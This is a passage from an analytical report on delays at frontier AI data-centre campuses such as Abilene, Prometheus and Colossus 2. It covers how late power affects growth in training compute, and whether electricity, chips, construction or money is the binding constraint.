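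Fairwater Atlanta has a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) projects no growth beyond the present 636 MW of IT power. The campus would need a peak PUE of nearly 1.6 to reach a gigawatt of facility power, so on current estimates it will never reach that milestone. The three-month slip in the table is for the completion of all four buildings instead. Two more buildings are under construction, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

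The choice of unit matters even more for Prometheus, which Meta promised would reach 1 GW in 2026. Assuming a peak PUE of 1.4, the campus should pass 1 GW of facility power in mid-January 2027, two weeks late. If Meta meant IT power, Epoch AI's projection has the campus reaching 1 GW in July 2028, 18 months late.

### Abilene from September 2025

Abilene went from one running building to an estimated eight in 13 months. The evidence in Epoch AI's record varies greatly from step to step.

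| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Satellite image, and Crusoe's announcement four days later |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | Completion date in a regulatory filing, consistent with images |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | A month's allowance after Oracle's post of 22 April |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement to investors |
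| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Comparison with the time an earlier building took |

The first two buildings opened about three months apart, but the next two took another five months. In January 2026, Building 3 seemed to have all its power and cooling equipment, and Epoch AI thought it was on track to start within three months. After Oracle's April post, Epoch AI moved its estimated start for Buildings 3 and 4 from 1 April to late May (*Changelog*, 2026). In the same review, it moved its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November.

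Buildings 3 and 4 may not have been online even by late May. Cleanview, citing a recent press release from Crusoe, reported in June that they were still not online. If so, they were about three months behind the March date in their building permits, rather than two.

The date for Buildings 5 and 6 could instead be too late. Epoch AI uses the day of Oracle's statement, but the chips could have been ready several weeks earlier, though the buildings were still being fitted out in late July.

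In March 2026, Building 8, one of the last two, looked roughly as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Building 8 would open in early November because it believed Building 3 had needed seven months from that stage. It has since moved Building 3's start to 23 May, nearly eight months after the September image. The same interval would put Building 8's opening at about 18 November. The date could be later if interior work at Building 8 went as slowly as it seems to have gone at Building 3.

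The database can also lag behind public information. According to its revision log, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), the database listed Abilene at 421 MW until 28 October, seven weeks after Oracle had announced 618 MW. Anyone using it in mid-October to measure the campus's delay would have missed about a third of the running capacity.

### Why the slips differ

The delays at Abilene, New Carlisle and the two Fairwater campuses came after the buildings had gone up. At Fairwater Atlanta, all the mechanical equipment on Building 4 seemed to be installed by February 2026, four months before the building opened. Images don't show the electrical testing and server installation indoors, so a forecaster who relies on them will tend to predict opening dates that are too early.

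Later phases have also slipped further than first phases at some sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Buildings 17 and 18 at New Carlisle to open on the 21st of that month. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) delays the opening by four months, to 19 October, because the cooling units beside the buildings weren't finished. The new date is a rule-of-thumb estimate based on a satellite image from early June. Based on that estimate, New Carlisle replaced Colossus 2 as the largest listed site for a few weeks.

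Prometheus is the only one of the six where finished buildings have clearly been waiting for power. Meta put up tent-like buildings to save time and is relying on new gas plants nearby to supply them. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) uses infrared drone footage from 31 August to estimate how much of the site was running. At the Socrates South plant, about 139 MW of the 200 MW of installed turbines was operating, and four of the six tents beside it had warm roof vents. Because the two shares, 69% and 67%, are close, Epoch AI counted four tents as operational.

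Twelve more tents to the north looked complete on the same date, but they had no operating power plant. Footage from 19 August showed no turbines running at the Socrates North plant, and by 8 September a full set was in place but not yet operating. Epoch AI expected that plant to start by the end of November and supply six of the tents. The other six, which account for 154 MW of IT power, are due to get power from a third plant in the summer of 2028, almost two years after the buildings looked finished. Epoch AI calls the 2028 date conservative, and Meta may find another supply sooner. Meta may also have left the tents without servers until then, so chips aren't necessarily sitting idle.

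Meta's Hyperion campus has no measurable delay so far, and its power should be available before its first phase opens. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) projects that substations for a 1.8 GW load will be in service in December 2026, 13 months before the first phase, which would have 1,632 MW of IT power, is due to open. Two buildings had finished roofs by April 2026. Epoch AI usually allows 150 days from that point, so they could have been ready in September. The projection still uses Meta's published date of January 2028, so part of the campus could open early.

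### The other Stargate sites

Six other American Stargate sites had no operating computing capacity in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's table. They make up most of the programme's planned capacity of over 9 GW. By late May, Abilene's four running buildings supplied about 6% of that planned total. But none of the six sites had yet missed an opening date that Epoch AI recorded. In April, Epoch AI reported that the developers expected to hand over the first building in Milam County by October and the first in Shackelford County by late 2026.

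Construction also began later at the other six sites, between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, compared with the second quarter of 2024 at Abilene. Abilene's first building took 16 months. At that pace, the first building at Shackelford County, where work began around August 2025, would be running in about December 2026, so zero energised power in June was to be expected.

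The completion dates for these sites are less reliable than those in the first table. Epoch AI's April survey gives five of the six the same completion date, the fourth quarter of 2028. The sites differ in size, developer and power source, so they are unlikely to all finish together, and the shared date probably comes from the programme's overall timetable.

### How much weight the record can bear

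Six slips are too few to support a precise average, and the dates behind them are uncertain. Epoch AI expects four out of five of its operational dates for record-holding sites to be within three months of the true date. For other sites, it allows six months. Most of the slips are no larger than those margins, but all six campuses were late. If each had been equally likely to be early or late, the chance of that would have been 1 in 64. The real chance is higher, because Epoch AI used similar methods for every site and could have been too optimistic about all of them.

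Epoch AI also notes that some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when its computing clusters come online. Epoch AI's own dates mostly mark the later stage, so energised capacity may have been delayed less than the table suggests, except at Prometheus.

Epoch AI revises its estimates for past dates as well as its projections. In June 2026 its table listed Prometheus as the world's most powerful AI site, with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s on 28 May. The current record gives 419,000 for that date, or 45% less. In April, Epoch AI had also removed five older data centres and one tent from the campus after an industry expert said they weren't part of the AI cluster. The projection of 1 GW by May 2026 predates that change, so some of the apparent slip at Prometheus probably comes from counting fewer buildings. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central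 Ohio AI Cluster* (2026) still gives more than 500 MW of installed AI computing, but it combines Prometheus with the rest of Meta's New Albany campus.

The result also depends on which campuses are compared. In June, Epoch AI expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the developer QTS, to have the equivalent of 990,000 H100s by 15 November. Cedar Rapids wasn't among the five most powerful sites Epoch AI listed in late November, and the fifth had only 637,000, so including Cedar Rapids would have added another late project. Google is also missing from the comparison because it spreads its computing across neighbouring campuses. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, which counts such clusters together, put two of Google's at the top of its ranking and New Carlisle fourth.

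The most serious limit is that Epoch AI's database includes a planned data centre only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Data City, the 5 GW Texan campus with no visible work on its site, could not have qualified. The data therefore show how late a well-funded project is likely to be once construction has started, but not how many announced projects get that far.

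### Discounting a 5 GW announcement

A forecaster can allow for both problems by splitting an announced total into stages, then giving each stage a chance of completion and a range of slips. The calculation is:

expected energised IT power = sum over stages of (facility power × chance of completion × chance of being energised by the date) / peak PUE

The next table gives illustrative assumptions for a hypothetical portfolio of 5,000 MW of facility power, all of it promised within two years. Each stage has three equally likely delays, measured in months.

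| Stage today | Facility power | Promised in | Chance of completion | Possible slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior work under way | 500 MW | 3 months | 95% | 1, 3 or 6 |
| Shell under construction | 1,000 MW | 9 months | 90% | 2, 4 or 12 |
| Land, power contract and permits, but no construction | 1,500 MW | 18 months | 60% | 4, 12 or 24 |
| Announcement only | 2,000 MW | 24 months | 20% | 12, 24 or 36 |

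The delays assumed for the second stage are based on the record of the frontier campuses. Two and four months represent ordinary delays, and twelve months represents a delay like the one at Prometheus. Completion rates for projects that haven't started can't be estimated from this sample. The 20% for projects that have only been announced is taken from the lower end of Thomas's estimate for proposed American gas plants, and the 60% is a guess.

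For the shell under construction, adding the three slips to the promised date gives power after 11, 13 or 21 months. Only the first date falls within a year, so if the project is completed, the chance of having power by then is one in three. With a 0.9 chance of completion, the expected capacity at one year is 1,000 MW × 0.9 × 1/3, or 300 MW. All three dates fall within two years, so the expected capacity by then is 900 MW.

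| Stage today | Promised within a year | Expected after one year | Promised within two years | Expected after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior work under way | 500 MW | 475 MW | 500 MW | 475 MW |
| Shell under construction | 1,000 MW | 300 MW | 1,000 MW | 900 MW |
| Land, power contract and permits | 0 MW | 0 MW | 1,500 MW | 300 MW |
| Announcement only | 0 MW | 0 MW | 2,000 MW | 0 MW |
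| Total facility power | 1,500 MW | 775 MW | 5,000 MW | 1,675 MW |
| IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4 | 1,071 MW | 554 MW | 3,571 MW | 1,196 MW |

After two years, the forecaster would expect about a third of the announced facility power to be energised. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the expected IT power would be 646 MW after one year and 1,396 MW after two.

Slip removes more power than cancellation in the first year, but cancellation removes more over two years. Of the 1,500 MW of facility power promised for the first year, cancellations remove 125 MW and slip removes another 600 MW. Over two years, cancellations remove 2,325 MW and slip another 1,000 MW. A forecast for next year therefore depends mainly on the progress of buildings already under construction, while a forecast for the year after depends more on which projects go ahead.

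Using the average slip instead of the range would be misleading. The average for the shell under construction is six months, which would move its opening to month 15 and cut the first-year total from 775 MW to 475 MW, even though the shell has a 30% chance of opening within the first year.

The expected value, 775 MW, isn't the most likely result either. If each stage were a single campus that opened all at once, the portfolio would have 500 MW energised after a year in about two cases out of three and the full 1,500 MW in most of the others, but never exactly 775 MW. This kind of average is more useful for a large portfolio than for a few campuses, and less useful if one event, such as the Texas pause, can delay several projects together.

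The estimates should change as projects move between stages. Suppose a satellite image showed that construction had started on the 1,500 MW project that has land, power and permits. If we gave it the same chance of completion and the same delays as the shell already under construction, its expected contribution after two years would rise from 300 MW to 900 MW. The forecast for the whole portfolio would rise by 36% without any new announcement. Doubling the chance of completion for the 2,000 MW that has only been announced would add nothing within the two years.

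## How does late power slow the growth of training compute?

If power always arrives late by the same amount of time, the largest AI sites have less of it than planned at any given date, but their growth doesn't slow. Growth slows only while delays are getting longer. The effect on AI models is less direct, because power is one of five factors that determine the size of a training run.

That size is the run's *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform while they train the model. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a run at a single site:

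training compute = IT power × FLOP per joule × utilisation × duration × share of the site used

A watt is a joule per second, so IT power multiplied by FLOP per joule gives the site's peak speed. *Utilisation* is the fraction of that speed that the chips achieve in training, which is below one because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. The last factor accounts for the owner using only part of the site for the run.

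### A run on 1.1 million H100-equivalents

In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of IT power, which works out to about 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 8-bit precision. Suppose xAI used 1.1 million of those H100-equivalents, almost the whole site, for 100 days at 35% utilisation (the duration and utilisation are illustrative).

peak speed = 1.1 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 2.18 × 10²¹ FLOP per second

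training compute = 2.18 × 10²¹ × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds = 6.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Epoch AI's largest published estimate of training compute is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The notional run would be 13 times larger. Companies seldom disclose training compute, so some newer models may already have used more than Grok 4.

The Grok 4 estimate is uncertain because it relies largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague". The equation gives a rough check. xAI trained Grok 4 at Colossus 1, which had 200,000 H100-equivalents from February 2025. At 35% utilisation, these chips would take 42 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations at 8-bit precision. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) puts the site's 16-bit speed at 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about half its 8-bit speed, so a 16-bit run would take about 83 days. Either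 run would fit between February and July, so the estimate is at least feasible.

Precision and sharing change the size of the notional run as much as a large power delay would:

| Assumption | Training compute | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 8-bit | 6.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 13 |
| The same chips at 16-bit | 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.6 |
| Half the chips, 8-bit | 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.6 |
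| Half the chips, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.3 |

The third row applies whether half the site is waiting for electricity or another company is using it. xAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while Anthropic rented capacity there and at the other Memphis site, according to SpaceX's May 2026 share filing, quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower rate for the first two months.

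The filing extract doesn't give Anthropic's share, but the price suggests it is large. At Thomas's estimate of $10–12 million a year per megawatt, $15 billion a year would rent 1,250–1,500 MW. Colossus 1 and 2 together had just under 1,300 MW of IT power in June. Either Anthropic is paying well above Thomas's estimate or it has taken most of the capacity, which would leave xAI much less than the full site for Grok 5.

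### Where the growth has come from

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, while the record for IT power has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives growth of about 1.4-fold a year in computing capacity per watt. On a logarithmic scale, extra power accounts for 70% of the growth in computing capacity and more efficient chips for 30%.

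The 1.4 figure is much less certain than either trend. Epoch AI fitted the compute trend to ten records and the power trend to six. When it varied the data to allow for errors, compute growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year and power growth from 1.5 to 2.9. Both series also start with Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, which had an unusually low 340 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

Other comparisons give slightly slower growth in efficiency:

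- Pilz and colleagues found that computing performance per watt rose 1.34 times a year at the leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and early 2025.
- Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had about 1,175 in June 2026. That is growth of 1.3 times a year between two sites with the same owner.
- OpenAI's total power rose from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its computing capacity rose about 17 times, so capacity per watt grew about 1.3 times a year.

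Training compute has grown faster than site compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval four to six). If that rate continues while site compute grows 3.3 times a year, the remaining factor of 1.5 a year has to come from some combination of longer runs, higher utilisation, a larger share of each site and runs that span several sites.

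Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. On a logarithmic scale, a third of fivefold annual growth is 1.7 times a year, slightly more than is needed to cover the gap. But if runs lengthened by 1.5 times a year, a run that takes 100 days in 2026 would take 225 days in 2028 and would pass a year in 2029.

A developer has good reason to stop lengthening its runs before then. Suppose it must finish a model by a fixed date and each run keeps the hardware it started with. A run of length *L* has to start *L* earlier, on a smaller site. If site compute grows at a continuous rate *g*, the total is proportional to:

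L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Growth of 3.3 times a year gives *g* = 1.19, so the best length is about ten months. Better training methods shorten it further, because a developer that starts later gets more from each operation. Epoch AI makes a similar opportunity-cost argument using trends in algorithms, hardware prices and budgets, and warns that growth in training compute could slow after 2027 when runs stop getting longer.

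Longer training runs could offset a small part of the slowdown caused by late power. If the growth of site compute slowed to 2.1 times a year, the best length for a training run under the same formula would rise from ten months to sixteen, because developers would gain less by waiting for a bigger site.

Higher utilisation can't fill the gap for long either. Going from 35% to 100% would multiply training compute by 2.9, which is less than three years of growth at 1.5 times a year. No real run gets close to 100%.

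The two trends also cover different periods, so the gap of 1.5 is approximate. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company-owned supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, so the gap already existed then and was probably wider.

It is also unclear whether the largest runs are still growing fivefold a year. Starting from Grok 4, that rate would give a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in July 2026 and one as large as the notional Colossus 2 run in February 2027. Epoch AI lists no run as large as 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Companies may be keeping such runs secret, or they may be choosing not to do them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies spend a lot of compute on experiments to find good training methods before they commit to a long run, and that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model without being markedly better than smaller rivals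 such as GPT-5. Companies may therefore keep their largest runs smaller than their power would allow.

### What a delay does to growth

Take a plan in which power doubles every ten months. If *P*₀ is the power at the start and *t* is the time in months, the planned power is:

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/10)

If every block of capacity arrives *s* months late, the power running at time *t* is what the plan promised for *s* months earlier:

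running power = P(t − s) = P(t) × 2^(−s/10)

For a slip of six months, the last term is 2^(−0.6), or 66%. This term doesn't depend on *t*, so the site's owner always has 66% of the planned power, and that amount still doubles every ten months. A three-month slip leaves 81% and a twelve-month slip leaves 44%.

The result changes if the slip keeps lengthening. Let it start at *s*₀ and grow by *k* months per month:

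running power = P₀ × 2^(((1 − k)t − s₀)/10)

The doubling time is now 10/(1 − *k*) months. If the slip lengthens by three months a year, *k* is 0.25, so the doubling time rises to 13.3 months and annual growth falls from 2.3 times to 1.9. The next table shows both cases for a plan that starts at 1,000 MW.

| Time | Planned | Slip stays at 6 months | Slip starts at 6 months and lengthens by 3 a year |
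|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 MW | 660 MW | 660 MW |
| After one year | 2,297 MW | 1,516 MW | 1,231 MW |
| After two years | 5,278 MW | 3,482 MW | 2,297 MW |

With the lengthening slip, the owner has 44% of the planned power after two years instead of 66%.

The 13.3-month doubling time depends on how an analyst measures the slip. The formula assumes that capacity arriving a year from now will be three months further behind schedule than capacity arriving today. If instead capacity *promised* for a year from now will be three months further behind schedule than capacity promised for today, the doubling time is 12.5 months. Forecasters should specify which measure they use.

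A constant delay reduces growth only while it is first appearing. If delays rose from zero to six months over a single year, running power would grow by a factor of 1.5 that year instead of 2.3, then return to the planned rate. An observer with only that year's data could mistake a one-off loss for a lasting slowdown. Growth rises above the planned rate while delays shrink. If they shortened by three months a year, running power would double every eight months until the backlog was gone.

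The loss of computing capacity depends on which chips go into the late building. If the owner installs the chips it ordered for the original date, the site is six months behind on both power and efficiency. With computing capacity doubling every seven months, that leaves 55% of the planned capacity. If the owner can install the newest chips available when the power arrives, the site is behind only on power and has 66% of the planned capacity.

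These reductions apply to plans and projections of future dates, not to Epoch AI's historical trends. Epoch AI fitted those trends to the dates when sites started operating, so they already include past delays. Taking another 34% off the trend line for a typical six-month delay would count the same delay twice. Extending a historical trend into the future already assumes that delays will change no faster than they did before.

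The trends also don't show how much faster the industry would have grown without delays. If the delays stayed about the same length, the companies' plans were also growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, and late power set them back by a fixed number of months. If the delays were getting longer, the plans were growing faster than that. To tell which happened, we would need the original promised dates for every record site since 2024, but the six delays measured in the previous section cover little more than a year.

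### Projected records for 2027 and 2028

In June 2026 Epoch AI predicted a pause in the growth of the largest AI computing site. It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 1 July and no other site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. After that, Google's Goodnight campus in Texas would reach 2.0 million in October 2027, QTS's Cedar Rapids campus 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028.

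Epoch AI has since revised the first part of this. In August it projected that Colossus 2 itself would grow to 1.82 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027. By late November it listed the site at 1.48 million, a third more than in the summer. Extending the trend line from June gives about 1.4 million for late November, so the record has kept up with the trend so far. If a pause comes, it will probably start around February 2027.

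It has also become less certain when the pause will end. Between June and September, Epoch AI pushed back its dates for the first two stages at Goodnight by six months each. If the later stage slipped by the same amount, its 2.0 million H100-equivalents would arrive in April 2028, after Hyperion is due. Cedar Rapids also seems to have missed its first milestone, which was due in mid-November 2026. Hyperion is therefore the most likely site to end the pause, and Epoch AI's November dashboard still lists it for January 2028.

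| Site and date | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million | 1,180 |
| Colossus 2, first quarter of 2027 | 1,531 MW | 1.82 million | 1,190 |
| Hyperion, January 2028 | 1,632 MW | 3.7 million | 2,270 |
| New Carlisle, March 2028 | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million | 880 |

The last two columns for New Carlisle use the June estimate of its computing capacity. On these figures, it would hold the record for power in March 2028 but have less than half of Hyperion's computing capacity.

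In the table, the record for computing capacity doubles between early 2027 and January 2028, while the record for power rises by only 7%. Nearly all of the growth in capacity would therefore come from more efficient chips, whereas since 2024 most of it has come from added power.

Even if Hyperion opened on time in January 2028, it would be 30% below the trend, which reaches about 5.2 million H100-equivalents by then. That shortfall is equivalent to being three and a half months behind. If Hyperion also opened three and a half months late, the median slip among the frontier campuses, the record would stay at 1.82 million, about a third of the trend's January value, until the middle of April and then double. The record moves in steps because it is set by one site at a time, so the formula's 66%, an average, is a poor guide to it.

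In its September analysis, Epoch AI found that the power records projected for October 2026 and February 2027 roughly follow the trend, but the three projected for 2028, at Hyperion, New Carlisle and Fairwater Wisconsin, reach only about half of it. Because the trend doubles every ten months, those three would be about ten months behind.

Epoch AI also fitted a trend line with a break in it to all eleven past and projected records. After the break, power grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, doubling about every 20 months. The delay formula gives the same slowdown if delays lengthen by six months every year. With compute per watt growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, site compute would grow by a factor of 2.1. For the compute used in training runs to grow fivefold a year, other factors would have to contribute a further 2.4-fold increase each year.

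Epoch AI calls the fit "at most weak evidence" of a slowdown, which seems right because five of its points are projections, with dates taken from construction plans rather than a measured change in delays. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a new campus that breaks ground in late 2026 is unlikely to set a record before the end of 2028. But owners can also expand existing sites, as the revision to Colossus 2 shows. Late openings could delay new records, and Epoch AI considers them more likely than early ones.

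Extrapolating trends in data up to early 2025, Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need two million chips and 9 GW. If both figures are IT power, reaching 9 GW by then from Colossus 2's 1,246 MW would take growth of about 1.7 times a year. That is slower than the record has grown since 2024 but faster than the line fitted to the 2028 sites.

### Training across several sites

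A company waiting for power at one campus can spread a training run over several campuses. In a common design, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their results over a long-distance connection. The equation then gives the compute for each site, and the run's training compute is the sum.

Linking campuses lowers utilisation, because chips have to wait longer for information from another site. If a company links two equal campuses and utilisation falls from 35% to 25%, the run is still 43% larger than it would be on one campus. Linking them is worthwhile unless utilisation falls by at least half.

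Pilz and colleagues expected companies to train across multiple campuses more often as single sites ran into power limits. As of June 2026, Epoch AI still considered this uncommon and knew of demonstrations only below frontier scale. Its records of single sites would therefore understate the largest possible training run only if companies have linked more campuses than they have disclosed.

Google is the company most likely to have done so, because it has clusters of neighbouring campuses. In Epoch AI's September data, its campuses at Columbus, New Albany and Lancaster in central Ohio had a combined 893 MW of IT power by mid-August, 94% as much as Colossus 2. Their computing capacity was about 640,000 H100-equivalents on the June estimates, just over half that of Colossus 2. These figures are not evidence that Google has trained one model across all three campuses.

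OpenAI's fleet gives an idea of how much a company could gain by training across several sites. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, while the largest single site in the world had 470,000. A run on half of OpenAI's fleet, even at lower utilisation, could have been larger than any run that fitted on one campus. But much of the fleet was in smaller rented sites that were used for other work, and some of the connections between sites would have been too slow.

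### Newer chips in old buildings

An owner can also increase computing capacity without new power by replacing its chips with newer ones. Colossus 1 has 340 MW of IT power and about 280,000 H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's present ratio of H100-equivalents to IT power, the same 340 MW would support about 400,000, and at the ratio projected for Hyperion, about 770,000. The newest racks need far more power and cooling in the same floor space, so an old building may need new cooling equipment first. The owner also has to get the chips, and can't use the building during the work.

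A late campus can make up some of the lost time by opening with newer chips. The notional 1,000 MW campus would hold 741,000 H100-equivalents with Blackwell Ultra chips, or 2.5 million with Rubin chips, using the lower of the two estimates for Rubin. If it opened six months late with Rubin, its total operations would match those of a campus that opened on time with Blackwell Ultra about eight and a half months after the original date. Its lead would grow from then on.

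This is a favourable case, because few delays end just as a chip three times as fast becomes available. The owner whose power arrived on time could upgrade too. A company that has already paid for Blackwell chips would have to sell them, use them elsewhere or install them late.

### Moving capacity from users to training

AI companies use the same kinds of chips to train models and to run them for customers (*inference*). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between inference and R&D, and that R&D had a larger share in 2024. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

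A company in this position can make its final run much larger by reallocating chips it already has. For example, a company with 1.74 million H100-equivalents might use half for research and development and half for inference. If a quarter of the research and development half is working on one final run, that run has about 218,000 H100-equivalents. Moving a fifth of the inference capacity to it would add 174,000 and make the run 80% larger. On the trend for single sites, that equals about six months of growth, so it would roughly offset a six-month delay at a new campus.

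A company that moves chips from serving customers to a training run has to accept slower service or fewer customers, and it can only move chips this way a few times. The chips also have to be at the same site as the rest of the run, or at a site with a fast enough connection to it.

Capacity can also move between companies. Anthropic got more computing capacity through its contract at Colossus 2 without waiting for a new campus of its own, though this probably left less for xAI. The five leading AI developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. That is 30% of the 20.2 million sold by then, so their computing capacity can still grow faster than the world's total supply if they rent chips that other companies would have used.

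Leading developers can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. OpenAI's computing capacity has been growing about fourfold a year, while quarterly sales of new capacity have been growing 2.5-fold a year. If all five developers grew as fast as OpenAI and the world's total grew at the rate of sales, they would be using every AI chip in the world by mid-2028. Epoch AI expects growth at the top developers to depend more closely on total production as their share rises. They would then have fewer chips to rent from others when a new campus opened late.

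## Is electricity what limits AI training, or is it chips, money or construction?

An input limits computing capacity, or *binds*, if more of it would put more chips to work while everything else stayed the same. Suppose a company owns 300,000 GPUs and has finished buildings for 250,000, live power for 200,000 and money for 400,000. It can run only 200,000, the smallest of the four numbers:

running chips = min(chips owned, chips the buildings can hold, chips the power can supply, chips the budget can cover)

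More chips or money would not increase the number of chips the company can run. More power would let it run up to 50,000 more, but beyond that it would also need more buildings.

What limits AI training also depends on the company, the location and the time frame. One company may be short of power while another is short of money. A company can't do much about its grid connection in six months, but over five years it can build a power plant or move to another state.

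### What each shortage would look like

| Limit | Chips | Sites | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Wait in storage | Finished buildings wait for a connection | Sites with live power command a premium |
| Construction | Wait in storage | Live connections go unused at unfinished buildings | Builders' wages rise |
| Chips | Go into service as soon as they arrive | Powered halls stand empty | Chips and memory cost more |
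| Money | Makers have unsold stock | Projects with permits and power stall | Lenders charge more or refuse |

The table leaves out unmet demand for AI services because any of the four shortages could cause it. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) describes how Anthropic's users hit tighter usage limits and frequent outages in April. The outages alone would not show whether Anthropic was short of power, chips or buildings. The article also quotes the head of a cloud company, who told the Wall Street Journal that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for".

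The gap between demand and supply may widen. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models for users is growing 3.4-fold a year, and demand for tokens (the units of text that models process) about tenfold. At those rates, a fivefold surplus would disappear in 18 months. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It also found that the newest chips could probably still serve all the world's users with a large open model, at least for short and medium-length requests.

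A company can be short of power without having idle chips. If it expects to get only 500 MW, it will order chips for 500 MW, even if it wanted more. Idle chips show only that power or buildings arrived later than the company expected.

### Microsoft's idle chips

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He said his problem was power, not the supply of chips, according to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*.

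His explanation fits a construction shortage almost as well as a power shortage. He described the difficulty as getting "the builds done fast enough close to power". He also said that he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for servers, so more grid power would not have helped him where the buildings were unfinished.

Nadella gave no number, and some chips would be idle even if power were plentiful. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into use about three months after they are sold, and its *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth is steady, about 20% of all the AI computing power ever sold would be in transit or awaiting installation. If the wait lengthened to six months, the share would rise to 37%. A count of uninstalled chips could therefore indicate a power or construction shortage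 only if it exceeded this normal stock.

Sites with live power seem to command a premium. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that companies such as Lancium and Cloverleaf are doing very well by selling or leasing land that has a grid connection or will soon get one. Buyers of on-site power plants now commonly pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue. Neither fact shows the price difference between similar sites with and without power, which would be a better measure of scarcity.

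Construction has also been a limiting factor in several cases. CoreWeave blamed late buildings for its shortfall in 2025. At every late frontier campus except Meta's Prometheus, the evidence points more to equipment or interior work than to the grid.

### Chips, memory and packaging

If chips were the main limit, powered halls would stand empty. CBRE's vacancy rate of 1.4% for the main US markets suggests that few do, but the rate measures only unleased space, so a leased hall still waiting for servers counts as full.

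Chip supply is tight all the same. An AI chip needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory that sit next to the processor, and *advanced packaging*, the manufacturing step that joins the two. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components by May 2026. A shortage would raise that share, but so would fitting more memory to each chip. NVIDIA's GB300 rack has 54% more memory than the GB200 rack it followed, so the rise alone doesn't prove a shortage.

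TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes and packages most of the leading AI processors, plans to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, and its customers are asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. This suggests companies would buy more chips if they could, but it doesn't show that they already have the electricity to run them.

Chip production is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s and twice as much as the previous quarter's shipments. If TPUs need as much power for the same computing capacity as the chips at Colossus 2, that quarter's shipments need about 1.7 GW of IT power, more than any single campus had in November 2026.

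Chip sales also indicate how fast power has to grow to keep up. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. Computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so the electricity needed for new chips grows by a factor of 2.5/1.4, or about 1.8, a year. SynMax's forecast of 14–16 GW of new American capacity in 2026 is 1.6 to 1.8 times the 8.9 GW that Jefferies counted worldwide in 2025. The comparison is crude because the two firms count differently and one covers only the United States, but it shows no sign of a large stockpile of unused chips.

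### Can the companies pay for it?

Anthropic tested the financial limit by borrowing against a business that was still small. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the company announced a plan in November 2025 to spend $50 billion on American data centres, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026 investors had committed nearly $50 billion in debt.

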